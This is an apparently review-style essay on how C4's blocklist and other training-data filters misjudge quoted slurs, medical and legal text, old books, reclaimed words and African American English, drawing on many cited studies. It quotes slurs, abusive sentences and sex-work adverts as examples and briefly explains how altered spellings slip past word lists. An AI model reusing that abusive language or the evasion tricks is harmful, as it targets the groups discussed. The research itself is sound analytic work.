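A word-list filter removes pages that quote or study offensive words along with abusive pages, and it removes medical pages that mention sex. C4's list removed a great deal of such text. When researchers sorted a sample of the removed pages into groups, less than a third fell into groups that were largely sexual. Trained models can do better because they use the surrounding sentence, but those that researchers tested up to 2024 still often misclassified quoted insults as abuse. Lists also miss hateful and sexual writing that contains no listed word.

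### Why a word match cannot tell use from mention

Suppose a blocklist contains "bitch" and "sex", and the filter comes across an abusive message and three harmless texts. All four are invented.

| Text | What the writer does with the listed word | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Message: "Shut up, you stupid bitch." | Insults someone with it | Removed |
| Court report: "The tribunal heard that her manager called her a bitch in front of customers." | Quotes another person's insult | Removed |
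| History of a slur: "People have called female dogs 'bitches' for about a thousand years, and women since about 1400." | Discusses the word itself | Removed |
| Sexual health page: "You can catch chlamydia from oral sex, so use a condom." | Uses it in its ordinary sense | Removed |

The filter checks only whether a text contains a listed word, so it treats the message, the court report and the history alike. Editing the list can't fix this, because if the developer removes "bitch", the filter will let through the abusive message as well as the court report and the history.

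A filter that recognised every quotation would still remove the health page, because its writer uses the word, though innocently, instead of quoting it.

Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, isolate this weakness with 72 pairs of sentences they wrote in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English in the Latin alphabet. Both sentences in a pair contain the same slur, but one is misogynistic and the other condemns or mentions the slur. A rule that marks every sentence with a slur as misogynistic is therefore right exactly half the time and never gets both sentences of a pair right. They designed the test to produce this result, so it demonstrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

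Their labels also show that people can disagree about what counts as using a slur. In their main example, they label a sentence that translates as "She was called [slur]" misogynistic and one that translates as "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong" harmless. But the first sentence could come from a court report. By their standard, someone who repeats an insult must also condemn it, which a reporter covering a trial usually isn't allowed to do.

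A poor test set can hide this problem. Yadav and Bhardwaj examined a public set of 500 Hinglish comments in which someone had replaced the offensive words with markers. A rule that looked only for a marker labelled all 500 comments correctly, because none of the 375 harmless comments contained one. A developer who tested a word list on data like this would see perfect precision but learn nothing about how the list treats quotations.

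### What C4's list removed

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the word list alone had kept out of C4. A program sorted the pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary, giving most weight to words that were frequent on a page but rare elsewhere. Sixteen clusters were largely sexual, and they held 31% of the pages. Other clusters concerned science, medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care. If the sample is typical, about 21 million of the 30 million pages that the list removed were outside the sexual clusters.

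The 69% of removed pages in the other clusters were not all collateral loss. Some of those clusters consisted of hate speech, which the list was meant to catch, and Dodge and colleagues give no separate figure for them. Individual pages may also differ from the rest of their cluster. A cluster about infant care may include an abusive forum post, and a sexual one may include sound advice.

C4 still contains plenty of science. The open-access publishers PLOS and Frontiers are among the 25 websites that contributed the most text to it. The list removed papers that contained a listed word, and in medicine those probably cover much more than sexual health. Clinical studies routinely report their patients' age and sex, so a trial of a blood-pressure drug could be removed because the word "sex" appears in its first table.

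Dodge and colleagues also read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual, and several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Their wording leaves it unclear whether they read 50 pages for each word or 50 in all. If they read 50 for each, they judged 11 "lesbian" pages and 18 "gay" pages harmless, and the true shares could plausibly range from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay".

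Even at the top of those ranges, at least half of the removed pages with these words were offensive or sexual, probably because pornographic sites use both words as labels. Losing the harmless pages still matters, because it leaves the corpus with fewer ordinary pages about gay people's lives.

### Would people have removed the same text?

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, asked two people to judge what filters flag. They ran four filters over sentences that mentioned a person's gender or region of origin, taken from an August 2024 web crawl. Two of the filters were word lists, the Shutterstock list and Hatebase, a list of slurs, and the other two were classifiers. They also ran three guardrails, which are models that check what users send to a chatbot and what it answers.

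Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They could also explain what harm might follow from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails had flagged.

The 88.5% is not an error rate for web text, and especially not for word lists. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose extra sentences on which the filters and guardrails disagreed. This probably raised the figure, since a sentence that only one system flags is more likely to be harmless than one that they all flag. The figure also pools word lists with classifiers and covers only sentences that mention gender or origin. The students also had to consider what would be lost by removing a sentence, which someone asked only "is this offensive?" would not do.

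The students did not always agree with each other either. They gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but two people who both keep nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72% of the sentences.

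Some of the decisions were hard, such as those about advertisements for sex work. The study records one advert for "call girls in Hyderabad" as worth keeping, because without it some sex workers might feel unrepresented. It records another, from a young woman offering "a very exclusive service" to a respectful man, as one to remove.

In one respect the study understates the loss from C4's rule, because the students judged single sentences and the rule removes whole pages. Someone who would delete one crude sentence from a long album review might still want to keep the rest of the review.

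Some of the flagged text is useful. One sentence explains that doctors scrape a little rough skin off a wart to see the tiny blood clots inside. A student wanted to keep it because people with warts would otherwise lose health information. Neither word list flagged the sentence, and the only filter that did was the classifier used for Dolma, another public training corpus. Replacing a list with a trained model therefore doesn't guarantee that medical text is kept.

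### Can a trained model tell the difference?

The best evidence on quotation comes from counterspeech, which answers hateful or false claims and often repeats them in doing so. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) collected pairs of harmful statements and replies, and asked several OpenAI models whether each text used the harmful language or mentioned it. One reply says the claim that Jews are born greedy comes from medieval stereotypes.

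GPT-4, the best model overall, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in only 7% and 8%, but it made the opposite error more often, mistaking half of the genuine misinformation for mention.

These mistakes carried over into moderation. When asked directly whether a text was hateful, GPT-4 answered yes for 9% of the replies that opposed hate. Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw subsidiary, flagged 20% of the same replies. Across hate speech and misinformation together, GPT-4 was about three and a half times as likely to call a reply harmful if it had mistaken mention for use.

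GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of the misinformation replies that contained quotation marks and 10% of those that did not, although the marks ought to help it recognise a quotation. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the language is especially severe. Few replies contained quotation marks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Word lists could ignore any match inside quotation marks, but the rarity of the marks also limits how much this would help. It would keep the history of "bitch" in the table above but not the court report, and anyone could get an insult past the filter by putting quotation marks round it.

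The researchers improved the prompt by adding a definition of use and mention, some examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. This reduced the share of replies to hate speech that GPT-4 wrongly flagged from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. That is a good tradeoff for most purposes, but Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can also disguise harassment as counterspeech, which a more lenient filter would let through.

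Later work suggests the problem is becoming easier for large models. In Yadav and Bhardwaj's study, the best of five simple classifiers labelled both sentences correctly in 82% of the slur pairs, and a frontier language model labelled all 416 sentences in the full test correctly. But that model had helped write the test, and the sentences were short and tidy.

Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, combined a word list with a language model. They collected terms that Wiktionary, the free online dictionary, labels as offensive or derogatory, and kept 3,904 in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek. The list finds a possible slur, and the model then reads the passage, together with a description of the word's meanings, to decide which one applies. One Greek entry can be a slur for a gay man but also means "sister" or "nun". The instructions tell the model to treat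 quotations as non-hateful. In the researchers' human evaluation, the combination did better than a language model without the list. The list is useful here because a match only starts the inquiry. (It also depends on dictionary editors who recorded offensive words and labelled them.)

#### Court judgments

Word lists are hard to apply well to legal writing because courts must often record exactly what someone said. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022), in *Pile of Law*, gathered about 256 gigabytes of English legal and government text. They point out that professional rules forbid judges and lawyers to use slurs, so in modern legal documents the words appear mostly in quotations, for example as evidence of discrimination at work. Filtering with a simple word list would remove these documents too.

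Henderson and colleagues also ran four automatic toxicity scorers on sentences from US Supreme Court opinions. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the court quoted a law against interracial marriage in order to strike it down. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), it ruled that Black Americans descended from slaves could not be citizens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the law quoted in *Loving* scored between 0.52 and 0.94, and the sentence from *Dred Scott* scored between 0.26 and 0.54. A filter with a cut-off of 0.51 would remove the *Loving* sentence with any of the four scorers, but the *Dred Scott* sentence with only one. The *Dred Scott* sentence probably scored lower because its language is formal and archaic.

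Giving a scorer more text did not reliably solve the problem. Adding the two sentences before and after a toxic one lowered one model's score by more than half the scale. Some of those drops may have been right, if the added context showed that the court was quoting. In other cases the passage was still plainly toxic, and the extra sentences had only diluted it.

There is a serious argument for removing some quotations anyway, because a language model learns from text in stretches of limited length. Henderson and colleagues give the example of RoBERTa, which reads at most 512 tokens at a time. If a long racist quotation in a court report fills that space, the model learns from it exactly as it would from the original speech, because the judge's criticism falls outside the space. The argument was stronger for models of that size than for later ones that take in whole documents, and it applies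 more to long quotations than to single words. Developers would do better to keep a long quotation and its context together than to delete both.

### Old books and scanning errors

Old books contain more offensive language than most modern publications, and also more innocent words that have since become rude. For example, the Shutterstock list includes "ass", which the King James Bible often uses to mean a donkey. C4's rule would therefore remove the entire King James Bible if someone stored it as a single document.

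In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) worked with Common Corpus, a large collection of public-domain text, mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In one set of historical newspapers they found many instances of "bitch", all referring to a female dog or another animal, so a word list would have been wrong every time it flagged the word there.

A classifier trained on modern web text did badly too. It tended to give higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters, which may suggest shouting on the web but may just be a headline in an old newspaper. It also reacted to words such as "fear" and "army". Arnett and colleagues therefore trained their own classifier on historical text. They labelled each passage by whether it promoted prejudice or violence, and ignored individual slurs so that the classifier would not rely on particular words.

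Their labels are weakly supported, because a language model produced all two million and the researchers checked them against only about 15 passages that people had read. Their reason for not deleting text is more convincing. A developer who uses web text can discard anything doubtful and still have enough, but digitised public-domain writing is scarce and no more eighteenth-century texts can be written.

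Scanning errors can also get books removed. Until about 1800, English printers often used the long s (ſ), which looks much like an f. Software that turns page images into text can confuse the two, so "suck" becomes "fuck". In the First Folio of 1623, Ariel in *The Tempest* sings "Where the bee sucks, there suck I", with a long s at the start of each "suck". If the software misread these as f, C4's rule would remove the whole play. Books on farming, nursing and the care of babies are at similar risk.

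It is unclear how many pages a corpus loses this way. The number depends on the age of the books and the quality of the software. Errors can also hide a real obscenity by garbling it. Correcting the text before filtering should help, because a developer who filters first will already have lost pages that correction could have saved. Arnett and colleagues ran a correction program before filtering, though some errors remained.

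Some libraries have decided not to filter such books. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a dataset of 242 billion tokens from Harvard Library's collections, keeps the original text and warns users that some of it is racist, sexist or colonial in outlook. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes a later pipeline for cleaning scanned text, has the same policy. Whoever trains a model on the books can then decide what to filter, with the full text available. Both papers also warn that the catalogue records may contain harmful language, sometimes because a cataloguer copied an offensive title. A word search of the records could therefore reject a book for its title or subject heading before anyone looked at the text.

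### What the lists miss

A writer can get past a word list by changing a single letter. Suppose there are three ways to type each letter of a four-letter obscenity: the letter itself, an asterisk, or a similar-looking digit or symbol. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 spellings, and a list with only the ordinary spelling catches one of them. A program can easily add the other 80, but the list would still miss versions with extra letters, spaces or deliberate misspellings. The developer could instead treat an asterisk as any letter, but then "d*ck" would match "duck" and "deck" as well.

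Disguised spellings let both scholarship and abuse through a word-list filter. Dodge and colleagues, like many researchers, print slurs with an asterisk in place of a vowel, and those spellings would not match the full words on the Shutterstock list. An abusive post with the same asterisks would also pass, as would the line in cipher from about 1500 that the *Oxford English Dictionary* quotes.

A lot of harmful writing uses only ordinary words. Stranisci and colleagues found that all four of their filters passed the advert for "a very exclusive service" and a sentence promoting sexual webcam shows. All four also passed 2,948 sentences that one of the guardrails marked as toxic or unfair to a group. These were only about 1% of the sentences the filters passed, and many may be harmless, since the students would have kept most of what the guardrails flagged. But two of the four filters were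 classifiers, so the two word lists alone must have missed at least as many.

Hateful text is hardest to catch when its wording is polite. One sentence in ToxiGen, a set of partly machine-written test examples, asserts that the amount of melanin in people's skin determines their worth, using only words that could appear in a biology lesson. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found that the services missed between 33% and 75% of the hateful examples in ToxiGen. On Civil Comments, a set of longer and more openly hateful texts written by people, the services missed between 2% and 28%.

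The same services also wrongly flagged counterspeech, partly because they relied on group names such as "black". These are trained systems sold to detect hateful text, and they may have improved since. A word list would do worse on the melanin sentence, because it cannot catch hateful text that contains no listed word.

Besides the leftover swastikas, Orr recounts, the *Washington Post* found pages in C4 from white supremacist sites and sites promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory. Any of these pages could stay in the corpus if it contained none of about 400 listed words, but the filter would remove a news report that quoted one of the sites' slurs in full.

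## Can a word list recognise a reclaimed word?

A reclaimed word is a slur that members of the group it targeted now use for themselves without contempt. A word list can recognise one only if the group spells it differently from the insult. Usually the spelling is the same, and the difference depends on who is speaking, to whom and with what attitude, which a list doesn't record. Systems that analyse the whole sentence do better, but a short text often gives no sign of who wrote it.

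### Three reclaimed words

"Queer" meant "strange" for centuries before it became an insult for gay men around 1900. In 1990 activists in New York founded a group called Queer Nation, and at that year's Pride march they handed out a leaflet headed "Queers Read This". The leaflet described the word as trouble because it reminded some gay people of what they had suffered as teenagers. Universities soon taught queer theory. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) cites research that ranks "queer" among the LGBTQ+ slurs people are least likely to find offensive. Some gay people still reject the word, especially older men who remember hearing it from attackers.

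"Dyke", a slur for a lesbian, is less settled. Women on motorcycles have led San Francisco's Pride parade since 1976 under the name Dykes on Bikes. When their club applied to register the name as a trademark in 2003, an examiner refused because the law then barred disparaging trademarks and dictionaries labelled the word offensive. The club responded with evidence from scholars and from lesbians who used the word with pride, and the trademark office withdrew the refusal in 2005. A man then objected that the name disparaged men, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2007 that he had no standing. The dictionary label was accurate about the insult but didn't cover what the club's members meant by the word.

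Many Black Americans use the n-word among themselves as a term of friendship, often spelling it with a final -a. Others want nobody to use it. The comedian Richard Pryor, who had used the word in album titles, gave it up after visiting Kenya in 1979. The NAACP held a mock funeral for it in Detroit in 2007.

### What changes when the word stays the same

Croom (2013), in *How to do things with slurs*, distinguishes the ordinary use of a slur to insult a member of the targeted group from its use to insult someone outside the group and its friendly use within the group. He explains friendly use through family resemblance, the idea that things can belong to one category by sharing overlapping features even if no single feature is common to all. On this view, a speaker can call a friend by a slur because of some of its associations, such as shared hardship, without expressing contempt.

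In a summary of Croom's article, Stoyle (2013) writes that speakers in hip-hop culture use the n-word to compliment each other and signal respect. She adds that young white fans usually don't know the word's history and so use it positively too. That seems doubtful as a general claim. Even where it is true, a Black listener may reasonably hear an insult despite the speaker's friendly attitude.

The philosopher Claudia Bianchi argued in *Slurs and Appropriation* (2014) that reclaimed use is an echo, much like irony. Someone who says "lovely weather" in a storm repeats a hopeful remark to mock it. A lesbian who calls herself a dyke repeats what hostile people say and lets her listeners see that she rejects it. This explains why outsiders can rarely do the same, since their listeners have less reason to assume that they reject the insult. Bianchi's account works less well for a word whose reclaimed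 sense is well established, such as "queer" in "queer theory", because students who sign up for a course in the subject probably aren't mocking anyone.

*The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (Galinsky and colleagues, 2013) reports ten experiments on people who apply a derogatory label to themselves. Participants were more willing to do so when their group had power, but individual power made no such difference. Afterwards they felt more powerful, and observers saw both them and their group as more powerful. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, the effect occurred with derogatory terms such as "queer" and "bitch" but not with "woman" or "straight". These results support the view that an insult changes when its target takes it over, but they concern people's impressions in experiments and don't show that a slur has become harmless when a stranger shouts it.

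### What a list leaves out

A word-list filter that blocks "dykes" removes a web page that says "We don't want dykes riding down our street", another that says "We dykes are riding down your street", and a page about Dutch flood defences. Adding more spellings to the list would not separate the first two pages, because the spelling of a word does not show whether the writer is a lesbian.

The n-word is a partial exception because the -a spelling is more common in friendly use. A list could include the older spelling and leave out the newer one, but the Shutterstock list doesn't make this distinction. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* gives the -a spelling as an example of what the list contains, so C4's rule removes a page of rap lyrics as readily as a racist tirade. Leaving the -a spelling off the list would save some of those lyrics, but it could also let through racist pages that use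 that spelling.

A web page can also have several speakers. In an interview, a woman may recall a man who called her a dyke and then use the word proudly for herself. C4's rule removes both the quoted insult and her own use of the word.

### How much the speaker matters

Dorn and colleagues measured how much people's judgement of a slur depends on who wrote it. They took tweets from about 3,000 people whose profiles listed non-binary pronouns and chose slurs that seemed harmless in context but that Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, had scored as highly toxic. They turned the tweets into 109 templates and put eight slurs into each, including "queer", "dyke" and "sissy".

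Six gender-queer annotators then judged the texts, two to each text. They rated every text once assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and once assuming that the author did not. They judged 15.5% of the texts harmful if the author was a member and 82.4% harmful if the author was an outsider. For roughly two-thirds of the texts, the right answer therefore depended on whether the author belonged to the group. A system that is given only the text has to give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

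Membership didn't excuse everything. When the annotators judged a member's text harmful, the writer had usually applied the slur to somebody else.

The researchers also tested two toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and Perspective, and three language models, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. When the author was supposed to be a member of the group, no more than 40% of the texts each system flagged were harmful by the annotators' standard. With basic instructions, LLaMA 2 flagged 90% of the harmful texts, but only 19% of the texts it flagged were harmful. When the researchers told it who the author was and gave it four worked examples, it flagged 78% of the harmful texts, and 40% of the texts it flagged were harmful.

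The systems also missed clues in the text itself. In 464 texts, both annotators thought the wording showed that the author was a member, for instance with the phrase "some of us". The published scores imply that only about 15 of these texts were harmful. With basic instructions, LLaMA 2 flagged about 220 of the 464, including 13 of the harmful ones. With the author's identity and the worked examples, it flagged about 80, including 11 of the harmful ones.

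One problem was that the language models behaved partly like word lists, reacting to particular words. Under basic instructions, the choice of slur alone explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, compared with at most 5% for the annotators.

These error rates probably overstate the errors on everyday text. Dorn and colleagues picked tweets that one classifier had scored as toxic, and swapping in other slurs produced some sentences that nobody would write. The language models are also several generations old. A newer model should be much better at detecting clues such as "us", but it still can't determine who wrote a text that contains no such clue.

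Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) had earlier compared real accounts in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* They ran Perspective on tweets by prominent American drag queens and found that it rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults, which linguists have described as a way of coping with hostility, and Perspective scored many of these as sincere insults. The comparison doesn't isolate reclaimed slurs, because swearing and sexual jokes could also raise an account's score, and polite wording could lower it.

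### The MultiPRIDE competition

In 2026, 19 teams competed to build systems that recognise reclaimed slurs in posts about LGBTQ+ people. Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues (2026) collected 4,983 posts in Italian, Spanish and English and had five native speakers judge each one (*MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026*). In 714 posts, or 14%, most of the five judged that a term was used in a reclaimed way.

The teams trained their systems on 60% of the posts, and the organisers tested them on the rest. The middle three columns below are calculated from the scores of the top-ranked system in each language. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

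| Language | Reclaimed posts in the test | Found by the best system | Other posts it wrongly called reclaimed | Agreement among annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 139 | 110 | 15 | 0.60 |
| Spanish | 88 | 52 | 28 | 0.30 |
| English | 59 | 22 | 45 | 0.16 |

The Italian result is good enough to be useful. The English result is poor, even though the winning team gave Claude 4.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, a database of reclaimed terms to consult. The English annotators barely agreed with one another, so the poor result may be due as much to the labels as to the systems. One English post labelled as reclaimed comes from someone who uses "tranny" only when working on cars, to mean the transmission. That is not reclamation under any of the theories above. A stronger model might well have labelled such posts differently and scored worse.

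Italian was easier partly because some writers scramble "frocio", a slur for a gay man, into forms such as "forcio". Every use of the scrambled forms in the test was reclaimed, compared with only 43 of the 148 uses of the ordinary masculine spelling. A word list could handle the scrambled forms correctly by leaving them out, at least until hostile writers adopt them.

The organisers expected information about authors to help, so they ran a second contest in Italian and Spanish that included each author's profile. The profiles helped very little. More than half of the systems entered in both contests did worse with them, and the largest gain was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many profiles contained only phrases like "Music lover" or "Madrid".

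Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, asked a language model to judge from each tweet and profile whether the author seemed to belong to the LGBTQ+ community or support it, then trained a second model on those judgements. Their combined system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish on their development data, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a simpler system without this step. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

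Even a successful version would be hard to defend. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge problems of privacy, consent and stereotyping. They used the guesses only to train their system and reported none about individuals. A developer who applied the method to a whole corpus would be guessing the sexuality of millions of people without their consent. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* calls working out an author's identity "both infeasible and ethically questionable".

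### From moderation to training data

All of these scores come from systems that judge single posts or short texts, as a social network's moderators do. The scores don't measure how many reclaimed uses a training-data filter removes, and none of these studies counted such uses in C4.

Stranisci and colleagues give an example from web text in which a writer calls "a blonde baby dyke" one of a work's most compelling characters. ("Baby dyke" is slang for a young or newly out lesbian.) Automated systems flagged the sentence, but the human annotators would have kept it.

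A filter that read whole pages might do better than the moderation results suggest. Tweets are short, but a page from a lesbian motorcycle club probably makes clear who is writing, so nobody would have to guess about the author's private life.

Taking a reclaimed slur off the blocklist, like taking off "bitch", lets abusive pages stay too. In MultiPRIDE's English test data, "faggot" and its plural had 48 reclaimed uses and 422 others. The organisers favoured posts with words such as "pride", so the reclaimed share is probably even lower on the open web. Some of the 422 may be quotations or neutral remarks, but a developer who took the word off the list would very likely keep far more abuse than friendly talk.

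Only 17 of the 121 English uses of "queer" counted as reclaimed, and only 5 of the 247 Spanish uses, but the remaining uses include neutral ones, such as the names of communities and academic subjects. Blocking the word would remove those too.

The harm a hateful page does also depends on where it ends up. On a social network, the person it insults may read it, but in a training corpus it does harm only through what a model learns from it. A model learns very little from one page among hundreds of millions, though a large number of such pages could matter. Hateful pages also tend to contain threats or other slurs, so a filter can often catch them without listing the reclaimed word. That is a good reason to leave "queer" off a blocklist, but a much weaker reason to leave off a slur that outsiders still use mainly as an insult.

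## Whose writing is removed most?

C4's word list removed about 40% of the pages that a dialect classifier labeled as African American English, compared with about 6% of those it labeled as mainstream American English. These figures are a rough guide, because native speakers found African American English in fewer than half of the pages they checked. Among pages that mention groups of people, the list was most likely to remove those about sexual orientation.

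A word list can affect text by a community and text about it differently. It might remove a Black teenager's post about a football match because of its slang but keep a newspaper report on Black voters, so researchers have to measure the two kinds of text separately.

### Writing in African American English

African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar. Many Black Americans speak it, as do some other people. A speaker may say "he running" for "he is running", or "he be driving" to mean that he often drives.

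Nobody can look up who wrote each of several hundred million web pages, so in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* Dodge and colleagues sorted pages by the variety of English they used. They relied on a model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. The model had learned which words were typical of tweets from areas with many Black, Hispanic or white residents. For any text, it gives a probability for each of these three groups and for "other", a category its makers had meant for Asian Americans. The four probabilities add up to 1, and Dodge and colleagues assigned each page to the variety with the highest, even if that was well under a half. A page with 0.40 for African American English, 0.35 for white-aligned English and the rest divided between the other two would count as African American English.

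Dodge and colleagues sorted the pages of C4 with and without the word list, and compared the two.

| Variety of English | Share of its pages that the word list removed | Share of the pages left in C4 |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

The list was nearly seven times as likely to remove a page classified as African American English as a white-aligned one. In absolute numbers the order is very different. By these figures, white-aligned pages made up about 96% of everything the list removed, and African American English less than 1%, because there was so little of it to begin with. (The four rates imply that the list removed 6.3% of all pages, whereas the published totals give 7.6%, so the dialect count may have missed some pages.)

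Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, repeated the count with the same classifier. They found 447,032 pages of African American English in C4 without the word list and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. That is reasonably close to the earlier 42%, so the count seems repeatable, but the classifier's mistakes would affect both results.

### What the dialect rates measure

There is good reason to doubt the classifier. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English, all with some linguistics training, to read 1,054 of the texts it had selected. They marked whether any part of a text had grammar or vocabulary typical of the dialect, even if it sounded unnatural. By this lenient standard, they found the dialect in 44.7% of the texts the classifier had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and in only 23.0% of those above 0.9.

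The classifier was least reliable where its scores were highest. Many of the misclassified pages were lists of search terms and musicians' names, such as Lil Wayne's. Presumably these names were common in the tweets from Black neighbourhoods, so a page that contains little else gets a very high score.

When the readers' results are weighted by the number of pages at each probability level, about four in ten pages showed the dialect. This estimate covers only about a fifth of the pages in C4 classified as African American English. The readers saw none of the rest, which had probabilities below 0.5.

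The removal rates therefore measure how often the list removed pages whose vocabulary resembles that of tweets from Black neighbourhoods. These pages include ordinary posts by Black writers, but also rap lyrics, music sites and spam, so the rates don't show what share of Black authors' pages the list removed.

The classifier and the blocklist may also depend on some of the same words, such as the n-word with a final -a. If that word makes the classifier more likely to label a page African American English, some pages will be counted as the dialect because of the same word that gets them removed. This would raise the dialect's removal rate even if the list matched nothing else in its vocabulary or grammar.

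Other results from the same study suggest that the list does remove a lot of genuine dialect. The readers found dialect more often in the texts the list had removed than in those it had kept. If that holds for all the classified pages, the removal rate for pages actually in the dialect is higher than 37%. This evidence is not fully independent of the list, because the readers could count vocabulary as well as grammar. But Deas and colleagues also used a program that detects 17 grammatical constructions, and all 17 were less frequent after filtering. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most common construction before filtering but ranked much lower afterwards. The ranking would not have changed much if the list had removed pages regardless of their grammar.

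The surviving pages in C4 that were classified as African American English are a poor sample of how people talk. About 12% share a run of at least eight tokens with a collection of hip-hop lyrics, compared with nearly 15% before the word list was applied. Of the surviving pages that did show the dialect, the readers thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a person. Others were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect, with lines such as "Ball out by clicking the link below".

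The list did remove some of what it was meant to. The readers judged 28.9% of the surviving texts inappropriate for a language model to produce, and the share was higher before filtering. But they agreed with one another on this question only slightly more than chance would predict, so the exact figure is unreliable.

Deas and colleagues studied only African American English. The 32% rate for Hispanic-aligned English still depends on the classifier alone and could be just as inaccurate.

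### Do newer filters treat the dialect better?

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automatic filters that do not use a word list. Some detect whether a text is in English, and others score its toxicity or quality. The researchers ran them on 235,490 African American English pages and as many white-aligned pages from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered web corpus. Thirteen of the filters gave the white-aligned pages better average scores, which makes those pages more likely to be kept.

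This result is only limited evidence that replacing a word list with a trained model solves little, because the test may have partly compared spam with ordinary prose. To be fairly sure of the dialect, the researchers used only pages with a probability of at least 0.8. In C4, native speakers had found the dialect in less than a third of the pages at that level, and many of the others were lists of search terms. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the test included many such lists, which any good filter should rank below ordinary prose.

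A second test used transcripts of conversations with speakers of African American English, tweets, and hip-hop lyrics, which are much more certain to be in the dialect. Eleven of the 16 filters gave the transcripts better scores than the other two kinds of text, and 12 rated tweets above lyrics. The test had no transcripts of white speakers for comparison, so it shows which kinds of text the filters favour within the dialect, but not how they treat the dialect itself.

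The first test also measured average scores rather than removal rates. A small difference in scores could remove many extra pages or hardly any, depending on where a developer sets the threshold. Some bias is likely, because earlier research found that language detectors and toxicity classifiers treat African American English worse, but the figure of 13 out of 16 is weak evidence of how large the bias is.

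### Pages that mention sexual orientation

For text about groups, Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for 22 patterns that match words such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "African American". They then measured how strongly each one went with removal, using pointwise mutual information (PMI). PMI compares how often two things happen together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI = log₂ [ *p*(mention and removal) ÷ ( *p*(mention) × *p*(removal) ) ]

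Suppose a word list removes 80 of 1,000 pages, or 8%, and 50 of the 1,000 pages mention lesbians. If the list removed those 50 pages at the same 8% rate, it would remove 4 of them. If it removes 20, that is five times as many as expected, and the PMI is log₂ 5, or about 2.3. A PMI of 0 means the list removes pages with the word at the average rate, and a negative PMI means it removes them less often.

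The words with the highest PMI were "lesbian", "gay", "heterosexual", "homosexual" and "bisexual". Words for racial and ethnic groups scored lower. Since "heterosexual" is among the highest, the pattern probably reflects the subject of sexuality more than minority status. A filter that treats hyphens as word breaks will remove an article about same-sex marriage because it contains "sex". The naval library's search for "racism" caught histories of racism for much the same reason.

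PMI doesn't distinguish harmless pages from offensive or sexual ones. Most of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" or "gay" in the sample described earlier were offensive or sexual, so the high scores come partly from pages the list was meant to catch.

The comparison with race is also uneven because the patterns included plain "black" and "white", which match a page selling black shoes as well as one about Black Americans. Harmless pages about shoes and paint would lower the PMI for these two words towards zero, or even below it. "Lesbian" has no such everyday second meaning, so the real gap between sexuality and race may be smaller than the difference in scores.

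### Mentions of women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier instead counted named people. They drew five samples of about 103,000 pages each from an August 2024 web crawl. A program found the names in each sample and matched them to Wikidata, a public database that records people's gender, birthplace and occupation. The researchers then divided the people into men and women, and into "Western" and "post-colonial". The post-colonial group covers people from formerly colonised countries and some ethnic minorities in the West, such as African Americans.

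The table shows the average number of mentions per sample, and the share that some of the filters removed. The filters in the last two rows keep pages that resemble Wikipedia, or that resemble pages recommended by users of the discussion site Reddit. They don't check for harmful text.

| | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions before filtering | 85,276 | 15,272 | 22,185 | 5,292 |
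| Shutterstock list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
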